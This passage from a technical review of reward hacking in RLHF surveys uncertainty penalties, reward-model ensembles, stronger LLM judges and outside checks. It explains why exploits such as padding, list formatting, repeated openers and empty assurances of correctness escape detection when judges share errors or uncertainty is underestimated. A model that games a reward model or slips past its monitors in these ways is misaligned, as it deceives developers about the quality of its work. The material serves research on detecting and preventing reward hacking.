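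| Repetitions | Unearned reward | Sum of the step penalties | Penalty on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 100 |

Step penalties remove a tenth of the unearned reward, however long the trajectory becomes, so the policy always gains from another repetition. A penalty on the total grows with the square of the number of repetitions and cancels the gain at ten repetitions. But it also takes 100 points from an honest 100-step trajectory if the reward model's errors are equally correlated in that trajectory. The developer would then need a larger $\tau$ for long tasks, or would have to compare the policy with a reference of the same length so that the shared error cancels.

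### A stronger restraint on uncertain answers

Banerjee, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward as it is and use the variance to weight the KL penalty. The training objective for an answer becomes

$$\hat R(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

so making an uncertain answer more likely costs more than making a certain one more likely. They illustrate the idea with a choice between three actions, where the worst action has the least reliable reward estimate. In 1,000 simulated draws, a policy that ignored the variance did worse than choosing at random 39 per cent of the time. Using the variance reduced this to 0.15 per cent.

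They give the optimal policy as proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat R/(\beta\sigma^2)}$, where $\beta$ is a constant, and compare the exponent to the Sharpe ratio, which measures an investment's return relative to its risk. This policy depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. With $\beta = 1$, the exponents of answers A and B are 0.75 and 8, which favours B. Subtracting 2.5 from both rewards changes the exponents to 0.125 and −2, which favours A. Comparison data can't determine which version is right. Solving the full constrained problem, in which probabilities must add up to 1, avoids this because the solution subtracts a constant from every reward before dividing by the variance.

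In their main experiments, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-weighted version for each of seven combinations of policy and reward model. The table shows how often the trained policies scored below the reference policy for three of these combinations.

| Policy and source of the reward | Ordinary PPO | Variance-weighted PPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten 2-billion-parameter reward models | 29% | 5% |
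| Mistral-7B, scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, scores from Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |

The method made the outcome more predictable, but the average reward did not differ significantly in any of the seven.

In six of the seven combinations, a language model gave each answer a range of scores. The training reward was a random draw from this range, and the true reward was its midpoint. The errors were therefore independent and zero on average, as the paper's theory assumes, which left no systematic error for a policy to exploit. The variance-weighted runs probably also had a much stronger KL penalty overall. A score drawn from a range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, while the ordinary runs used a weight of 1. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same average weight.

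*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (UARD) instead gives a reward less weight when value networks or annotators disagree about it. It reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer reward-hacking incidents in gridworlds, and also tests the method on simulated walking and hopping robots. The annotators were synthetic, so these results don't establish whether disagreement among real raters shows where a reward model is wrong.

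### Reweighting answers within a group

Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares them. Each answer's effect on the policy depends on its advantage, $(r_i - \mu)/s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how one overrated answer can distort the advantages. In its example, the prompt asks for a brief and practical tip. A concise answer gets a reward of 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords gets 20, which raises the average of the four answers to 9. The long answer's advantage is +1.66 and the concise one's is −0.15, so training discourages the better answer.

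The UARM method trains a reward model on numerical ratings to predict the quantiles of the rating an answer would receive. Suppose the quantiles divide the scale into ten bands, each of which should contain the rating 10 per cent of the time. For each held-out answer, the method finds the smallest number of neighbouring bands for which the narrowest block of that many bands contains the actual rating. If nine bands are enough for 90 per cent of these answers, the method reports the narrowest block of nine bands for each new answer. A wide block means high uncertainty.

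This procedure, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the block contains the true rating at least 90 per cent of the time, even if the predicted quantiles are poor. The guarantee assumes that the new answer and the held-out answers are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source. Policy training breaks this assumption. Suppose the blocks miss 10 per cent of the held-out ratings, and all the misses are on padded answers. If the policy learns to pad half of its answers this way, the blocks could miss half of the true ratings. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during training may make the blocks unreliable, and propose recalibrating during training as future work.

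UARM converts each block's width into a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$, then subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate the real variation, $S^2$. The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{S^2}{S^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{S}$$

In the example, the variance of the four rewards is about 44. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the long answer and 1 for the other three. Then $S^2$ is about 18, and the long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the concise answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the long answer still counts fully towards the group's mean. Weighting the mean by reliability as well would correct this.

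A single very uncertain answer can also stop learning from the whole group. If the long answer's noise has a standard deviation of 14, the average noise variance exceeds 44, $S^2$ falls almost to zero, and so do all four advantages. UARM makes this more likely because its noise variance is four times too large. It divides the width of the 90 per cent interval by 1.645 to get the standard deviation, but a normal distribution's 90 per cent interval is about 3.29 standard deviations wide.

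Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on three datasets with numerical ratings. On the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty, it explained 54.3, 79.4 and 98.5 per cent of the variance in the ratings, compared with 52.7, 77.0 and 95.5 per cent for the best of the other methods. In the abstract, they also claim less reward hacking and better policies, but they report results only for predictions on existing answers and leave a broader evaluation of policy training to future work.

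### A penalty for unfamiliar answers in best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't change the policy, so a penalty only has to reorder the candidates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching states it predicts badly. Their method, caution, penalises bad prediction instead. They train a small network to reproduce one of the reward model's internal layers on ordinary answers from the policy. The network's squared error on a new answer measures how unfamiliar that answer is, and the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the answer's score.

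In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions, and an open reward model trained on the OpenAssistant dataset ranked up to 512 answers to each. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table shows the highest accuracy at any $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
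| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination works best and prevents most of the decline. On the other two tests, which have harder or very different questions, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer works better. Yu and colleagues attribute this to misleading reward model scores on such problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty reduces the decline, but it remains large.

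Accuracy depends on the weight given to the penalty. On GSM8K at $n = 512$, it rose from 72.5 per cent with a weight of 0.2 to 81.0 per cent with a weight of 0.8, then dropped to 79.8 per cent with the penalty alone. Yu and colleagues argue that the method needs no delicate tuning because weights of 0.6 to 0.8 all work well, although they expect the best weight to vary with the task and the reward model. Finding the best weight requires some measure of true reward, which is available for mathematics problems with known answers but not for open-ended writing.

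The small network must also reproduce features well, but not too well. Larger versions had roughly half the error, but their accuracy at $n = 512$ was 78.4 to 80.2 per cent, compared with 81.3 to 82.2 per cent for the lightweight versions. According to Yu and colleagues, a network that is too good also reproduces the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

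The main drawback of caution is that good answers, like the novel proof, can be passed over because they are new. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier method by Huang, Block and colleagues, which they consider too conservative because it keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the policy's own. They argue that a penalty on individual answers can be more selective.

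Caution still measures how unfamiliar an answer is, not whether it is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, it moves a wrong answer from first place among 1,000 candidates to 996th, probably because the answer ignores the required format. A correct answer with the same formatting fault could also be ranked lower. The paper's proof that caution beats ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling avoids this problem by assuming that the true reward depends only on familiar features, so unfamiliar features cannot make an answer better.

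### Keeping the policy on supported text

A penalty on every score can also change how familiar answers rank against one another. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, intervene only when the policy writes something that the reward model's training data would not contain. Their method is Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). The reward model keeps a second output that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in its own training answers. If $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the predicted probability of token $a$ after text $s$, the value of writing $a$ is

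$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \beta(a\mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. A neural network rarely predicts a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the test needs a small cut-off.

Suppose that after some opening a supported token leads to a reward of 2, while an unsupported one leads to a proxy reward of 5 but is assigned the value $Q_{\min} = -10$ instead. If the policy picks the unsupported token 20 per cent of the time, the value of the opening is $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 10 = -0.4$, so training discourages the opening as well as the token. Once the policy stops picking that token, the value of the opening rises to 2. Dai and colleagues prove that the values of supported tokens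 are then the same as in ordinary training, and that the policy improves until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

The test identifies less reliable scores. In RLHF runs, the reward model's ranking of answers agreed with a gold reward model 75.9 per cent of the time when the answers contained only supported tokens, but 58.1 per cent of the time when they contained unsupported ones. The reward model still got about a quarter of the supported comparisons wrong, and BSPO does not correct those errors.

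The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, three proxies with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca as the policy. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising with all three proxies. The five comparison methods included a KL penalty and two of Coste and colleagues' rules applied to four reward models, and most of the five overoptimised. BSPO also kept the gold reward from declining at larger KL divergences than the KL penalty did, which supports the view that distance from the starting policy is a poor guide to where the reward model is reliable.

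Dai and colleagues point out that human preferences are less consistent than a gold model's, that BSPO assumes a well-trained reward model, and that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answer. The method also has the main drawback of caution, since it stops the policy from learning any good answer that needs an unsupported token. And it may miss repetition. Language models often assign a higher probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times, so every token of a repetitive answer may pass the test.

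### Asking a stronger judge

A developer who sends an uncertain case to a better judge doesn't have to decide in advance whether a new kind of answer is good. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the judge. Using it to judge every answer would be too slow for training, so a smaller model handles the comparisons where its uncertainty is low.

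The smaller model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads two answers together and predicts the difference in their rewards, which avoids the problem of the undetermined zero. Its uncertainty estimate is epistemic because it depends on how far the pair lies from the training comparisons. Xu and colleagues leave out aleatoric uncertainty because a better judge may not help much on a question that divides people. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides which answer is better or declares a tie.

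They compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
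| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the uncertain pairs, 42.5 per cent of the total, to the judge brought most of the gain from judging every pair. This took 609 seconds, against 107 seconds without the judge and 1,113 seconds with the judge on every pair. Selecting pairs at random took 541 seconds, because the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, which tend to be harder.

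The gains in policy training were smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the trained policy's win rate was 28.1 per cent without the judge. It rose to 29.8 per cent when the judge decided the most uncertain 18.3 per cent of pairs, and to 28.5 per cent when it decided a similar number of random pairs. When the judge decided only 6.4 per cent of pairs, chosen at random, the win rate was 26.5 per cent, lower than with no judge. Help from a better judge shouldn't make a policy worse, so differences of one or two points may be mostly noise.

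Converting the judge's verdicts into rewards is another concern, because each verdict is treated as nearly certain. With an assumed 1 per cent chance of error, a verdict for one answer becomes a reward gap of 4.6. The pairs on which the smaller model was least certain can then affect the policy most, and a wrong verdict does more damage than an uncertain score would have done. Reducing the gap when the judge reverses its verdict after the answers are swapped would limit this.

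Xu and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, sending the most uncertain pairs to human raters and retraining the smaller model on the new labels. The smaller model could then learn to score the kinds of answers the policy has begun to write, so fewer of them would have to go to the judge.

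## Exploitation that the uncertainty estimate does not show

If only uncertain comparisons go to a stronger judge, nobody checks the ones that the reward model gets confidently wrong. Penalties have the same gap, because they act only where the estimate is high. The argument for relying on such an estimate has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Exploitation happens on answers unlike the reward model's training data.
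2. The uncertainty estimate is high on such answers.
3. So high uncertainty marks exploitation, and low uncertainty means that a score is safe to optimise.

Each premise holds only in some cases. Even if both always held, they would imply only that exploits are uncertain, not that most uncertain answers are exploits.

### Exploits among familiar answers

Some evidence supports the first premise. In the experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), reward hacking was more apparent when the proxy reward model had less training data. Label noise made it worse, but it also occurred without noise. If more data reduces exploitation, some of the exploitation must come from gaps in the data, which epistemic uncertainty should measure.

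More data does not help when raters share a mistake. Suppose they compare a hedged correct answer with a confident wrong one, and 70 per cent choose the wrong one. After 100 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the wrong answer 0.85 points ahead, with a standard error of 0.22. After 10,000 comparisons, the wrong answer is still 0.85 points ahead, but the standard error is 0.022, so the estimated uncertainty is ten times smaller even though the ranking is still wrong.

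Epistemic estimates would therefore be low, and an aleatoric estimate would show only a 70-to-30 split, which looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. A policy that adopts the confident tone gains reward while its outputs remain similar to the reward model's training data.

An exploit can also consist of answers that are individually harmless. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write a counsellor's next reply, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. In a second experiment, on short stories, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. In both experiments, the reward model's score kept rising while scores on outside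 benchmarks rose and then fell.

Starting reply after reply with "Okay" is a fault, even though the word is fine in any one of them. Neither a score nor an uncertainty estimate for a single reply can detect this repetition.

### Different pretraining, different errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the second premise more thoroughly in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: TL;DR summaries, helpful dialogue, and news summaries that agree with the source (XSum/NLI).

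The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest ones for TL;DR averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models disagreed much more about answers that one of them had selected. The table shows the average reward of TL;DR summaries chosen by one of the largest models.

| Reward model that scores the chosen summary | One sample | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
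| The one that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 |
| Another with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| Another with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 |

About a quarter of the apparent gain of 2.21 points disappears when reward models with different pretraining judge the policy. Reward models with the same pretraining detect less than half of that overstatement, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that ensemble members built on one pretrained model are too alike. The reward models' rankings also diverged during reinforcement learning, most with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. So disagreement grows as the policy moves away from the data, as the second premise requires.

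Eisenstein and colleagues then built two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a pretrain ensemble come from different pretraining runs, while those of a finetune ensemble share a single run. The next table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the selected answers above those of the starting policy.

| Scorer (3 billion parameters, average score) | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 |
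|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

A second evaluator, PaLM 2, had no exposure to the preference data. Its results also favoured pretrain ensembles on TL;DR, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on helpful dialogue.

Reinforcement learning changes a policy much more than choosing among 64 samples does. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against their smallest TL;DR reward models and weakened the KL penalty, the reward assigned by the larger model fell for all three kinds of scorer.

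| Weight of the KL penalty | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

Diversity in pretraining reduced the fall but did not prevent it. Pretrain ensembles of the two larger reward model sizes, however, showed no fall. That result may be too favourable, because the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it evaluated. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking in these policies.

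### Five habits that the ensembles rewarded

To see what had survived, Eisenstein and colleagues examined the answers of policies trained against pretrain ensembles. They identified five changes:

- In helpful dialogue, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data.
- TL;DR summaries became about twice as long.
- The longest passage that a TL;DR summary copied from the post also doubled in length.
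- XSum summaries became much shorter.
- XSum summaries contained fewer numbers. Vaguer statements are harder to get wrong.

Policies trained against individual members developed the same habits, so Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the members rewarded those habits. The members agreed less on lists, and only three of the five drove the share of responses formatted as lists to about half. But an ensemble that averages its scores can reward a habit even when some of its members don't.

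The preference data favored these habits only slightly, if at all. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. They expect dropout to have the same weakness and recommend methods that measure distance from the data. Such a method would probably flag a summary twice as long as normal. It would be less likely to flag the lists, because about one in twelve answers in the data is already a list.

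Some answers exploit errors in only part of an ensemble. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes policies that quickly find such answers, and the members' disagreement then gives a useful warning. Whether a warning appears depends on how much of their error the members share.

### Shared error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate these two parts of the error. They consider $J$ judges, where a judge is any model that scores answers. Judge $j$ gives an answer its true quality plus an error $e_j$, with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between the errors of two judges. The error of the panel's mean score then has the variance

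$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big)$$

and the expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The two expressions add up to $\sigma^2$. A single judge's error variance therefore splits exactly into a part that survives averaging and a part that shows up as disagreement. For five judges with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a correlation of 0.8, the mean keeps $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.84$ of the variance, and disagreement shows $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The panel is worth

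$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho} = \frac{5}{4.2} \approx 1.2$$

independent judges.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

For a given error variance $\sigma^2$, the panel whose judges disagree least has the least reliable mean. Adding judges barely helps when their errors are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of judges would be only as reliable as 1.25 independent ones.

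These formulas assume that all judges have the same error variance and that no judge is unusually generous or strict on a particular prompt. Such an offset would add disagreement without changing which answer the panel prefers.

### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared part

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic can recover the shared error from the judges' scores without further assumptions. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. For any function $h$ of the answers that averages zero over the answers considered, adding $h$ to the true quality of each answer and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged.

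Suppose all five judges give a padded answer 8 points and a concise one 6.

| | Padded answer | Concise answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from every judge | 8 | 6 |
| First possibility: true quality and shared error | 8, error 0 | 6, error 0 |
| Second possibility: true quality and shared error | 5, error +3 | 9, error −3 |

The padded answer is better in the first case and much worse in the second. The judges' scores are identical in both cases, so anything computed from them is identical too, including their spread, lowest value and any weighted average. The penalties and worst-case rules that developers apply to ensembles therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

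The proof leaves two ways to recover the shared part of the errors. One is to assume something about the structure of the errors, as some methods for combining judges do, but this works only if the assumption is true. The other is to use a measure of quality from outside the panel.

### How much a search can gain from shared error

A policy that generates $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score will tend to find large errors. The loss in quality follows from a short argument. Let $q$ be an answer's quality and $z$ the error in its average score. The chosen answer scores at least as high as the best one, so

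$$q_{\text{chosen}} + z_{\text{chosen}} \ge q_{\text{best}} + z_{\text{best}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_{\text{best}} - q_{\text{chosen}} \le z_{\text{chosen}} - z_{\text{best}}$$

The loss is therefore no larger than the gap between the highest and lowest errors among the $K$ answers. If very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$, the highest error is on average at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The same limit applies to the size of the lowest, which gives

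$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,q_{\text{best}} - q_{\text{chosen}}\,] \le 2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The next table gives the bound on the highest error, again with $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| Panel | $v$ | 32 answers | 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.8 | 0.84 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Five independent judges | 0.20 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Adding four judges with highly correlated errors lowers the bound by only 8 per cent, whereas four independent judges would lower it by 55 per cent.

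The bound requires the condition on large errors, which the heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* would violate. It also covers searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the average error stays at zero given everything observed so far. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that policy training can break this condition by moving the policy towards answers for which the judges are poorly calibrated. Their guarantee therefore applies to selecting among answers from a fixed policy, not to a whole training path.

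The simulations covered 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of answers, with errors that met the assumptions. The highest error reached 79 per cent of its bound, but the loss in quality never exceeded 12 per cent of its bound. The bound on quality loss is therefore very cautious even when the assumptions hold.

### Tests with real reward models

In their first test on real models, Afrin and Shihab used panels of up to four reward models from three families, with a separate reward model as the stand-in for true quality. The four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. A small language model, SmolLM2, generated 32 answers to each prompt. Averaging the scores of four reward models instead of using one reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's quality from 1.19 to 0.80, but reduced the loss in quality only from 1.80 to 1.62.

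A second test used GSM8K, where quality can be checked against known answers. Afrin and Shihab evaluated all 31 possible panels drawn from five reward models on 120 problems. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37 per cent of the problems, but choosing the answer with the highest average score across all five reward models gave a correct one for only 12 problems, or 10 per cent. Using the lowest score instead, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, raised this to 13. The single reward model chosen in advance as the best on other problems selected a correct answer for nine. None of these differences from the plain average is statistically clear.

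Five reward models together selected better than the average single model, by 2.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). Using the disagreement within the ensemble added no detectable further benefit, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected because the generator solved only 3 per cent of its attempts and there were so few test problems.

### Selection for underestimated uncertainty

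A policy can evade an uncertainty penalty even without shared errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* calls its assumed bound on the reward error a "correlation" between uncertainty and misspecification. Unlike a bound, a correlation allows exceptions, which matter once a policy starts to optimise. A policy that maximises reward minus uncertainty gains the most from answers that are overrated and whose uncertainty is underestimated.

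Suppose a policy can produce many exploits that the reward model overrates by 3 points each. Their estimated uncertainties are normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Subtracting the uncertainty cancels the unearned reward of a typical exploit. But a search for the highest penalised score selects the exploit with the lowest estimated uncertainty.

| Exploits considered | Estimated uncertainty of the chosen one | Unearned reward after the penalty |
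|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Doubling the penalty turns the typical exploit's gain of 3 points into a loss of 3, but the best of 1,000 exploits still gains 2.2 points. Because the uncertainty estimates are right on average, a test on randomly drawn exploits would not reveal this problem. Detecting it requires a test on answers that the policy found while optimising the penalised reward.

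In theory, the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem because its worst-case bound holds for all policies at once, including the one the search selects. But real neural reward models do not meet the conditions for that guarantee.

A developer can reduce the selection for undetected exploits by keeping a second estimator out of the reward and using it only for monitoring. Repeatedly choosing checkpoints or settings because the second estimate is low would gradually bring that selection back. If the second estimator shares the first one's errors, it will miss the same exploits from the start.

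### When most alarms are false

Even if most exploits have high uncertainty, the share of high-uncertainty answers that are exploits depends on how common exploits are. Suppose 1 per cent of a policy's answers are exploits, and a detector flags 90 per cent of exploits and 5 per cent of other answers. In 10,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 exploits and 495 of the 9,900 other answers. Only 90 of the 585 flagged answers, about 15 per cent, are exploits.

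| Share of answers that are exploits | Alarms per 10,000 answers | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 509 | 2% |
| 1% | 585 | 15% |
| 10% | 1,350 | 67% |
| 54% | 5,090 | 95% |

The last row is plausible. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and two language-model judges both labelled 681 of 1,258 runs, or 54 per cent, as reward hacking. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, over 90 per cent of replies at the end of training showed at least one of the habits that their method had identified. Early in training, when intervening would take the least effort, exploits are rare and most alarms are false.

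An alarm that is right 15 per cent of the time can still be useful. If a stronger judge reviews the flagged answers, it finds 90 of the 100 exploits by reading 585 answers instead of 10,000. Penalising every flagged answer does more harm, because more than five in six of the penalties fall on answers that are not exploits. Many of those answers would be good but unfamiliar, like the novel proof.

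Tracking uncertainty along a trajectory increases the number of false alarms. If each of 100 steps has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 99.4 per cent of harmless trajectories will trigger at least one. Keeping the rate for whole trajectories at 5 per cent requires a rate of about 0.05 per cent per step, and a threshold that strict would miss more real exploits.

The assumed 90 per cent detection rate is also generous. If the whole ensemble overrates an exploit, its uncertainty estimate is no higher than that of an ordinary answer, so the detector would flag only about 5 per cent of such exploits. If all exploits were of this kind, only 1 per cent of the flagged answers would be exploits, the same share as in a random sample.

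### More varied judges

Models from different developers can also share errors, though perhaps fewer than similar models do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. The first five models alone were worth 1.96.

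The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of the questions, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. A simulation that assumed independent errors predicted about 94 per cent accuracy for the vote. All nine models were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the questions, and when they were unanimous they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the simulation's prediction, even with access to the correct labels.

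Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But difficulty accounted for only 7 per cent of the gap, or 13.5 per cent when Kohli sorted the questions into finer levels. The panel was also worth about two votes on RewardBench, whose questions are closer to a reward model's task.

These questions were fixed in advance, whereas policy training searches for whatever the judges have in common. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K problems. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled up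 with empty assurances, for example that the stated answer was the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself, a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral model. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed as before. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even though the answers were wrong. Models from different families can therefore share an error that optimisation can exploit.

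### Checks on quality from outside

Giving the evaluator a small share of the true answers worked better in the same experiments. When Rentschler and Roberts supplied them for 10 per cent of the training problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1 per cent it declined only slightly. They attribute this to the known answers anchoring the evaluator's judgement of correctness. The result comes from one kind of task with short numerical answers, and many open-ended tasks have no such answers to supply.

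For such tasks, Baldo and colleagues used a language model instead of an answer key. Every five training steps, it reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their reward scores and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A second model checks every new answer against the list, and each match deducts half a point. The table shows the benchmark scores at the best checkpoint and late in training.

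| Training reward | Counselling | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 → 3.39 | 58.9 → 56.0 |
| With the penalties | 3.92 → 3.84 | 62.1 → 60.8 |

In counselling, the number of listed habits per reply fell from more than four to fewer than two. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not prevent reward hacking, and the penalties still helped after retraining.

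This method detects exploits by how often they occur, so it works best on those that are already widespread. It samples two answers to each of 16 prompts and keeps a penalty only if the exploit appears in answers to at least two of the prompts. If exploits are spread evenly across prompts, one that affects 1 per cent of answers meets this condition in about 4 per cent of checks, and one that affects 10 per cent meets it in about 84 per cent.

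Researchers can also test an outside check by planting the faults themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that puts known biases into a judge, and an automated system that detects the resulting exploits in a policy's training answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy graders, reports that policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and that an auditing agent flagged all six hacked runs. This result is encouraging, but with only six runs it is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 60 per cent.

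A check from outside the reward model isn't necessarily independent of it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge with the unanimous verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and treats this panel as a stronger reference but not as ground truth. The training judge and the panel apply the same rubric, a written list of criteria. If the rubric rewards the wrong thing, both will give credit for it, and comparing them will show no problem. *Checking the Checkers* describes such a case. With a strong judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria did not trend upward during training, yet judges who did not use the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent of prompts.

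### Correcting with two anchors

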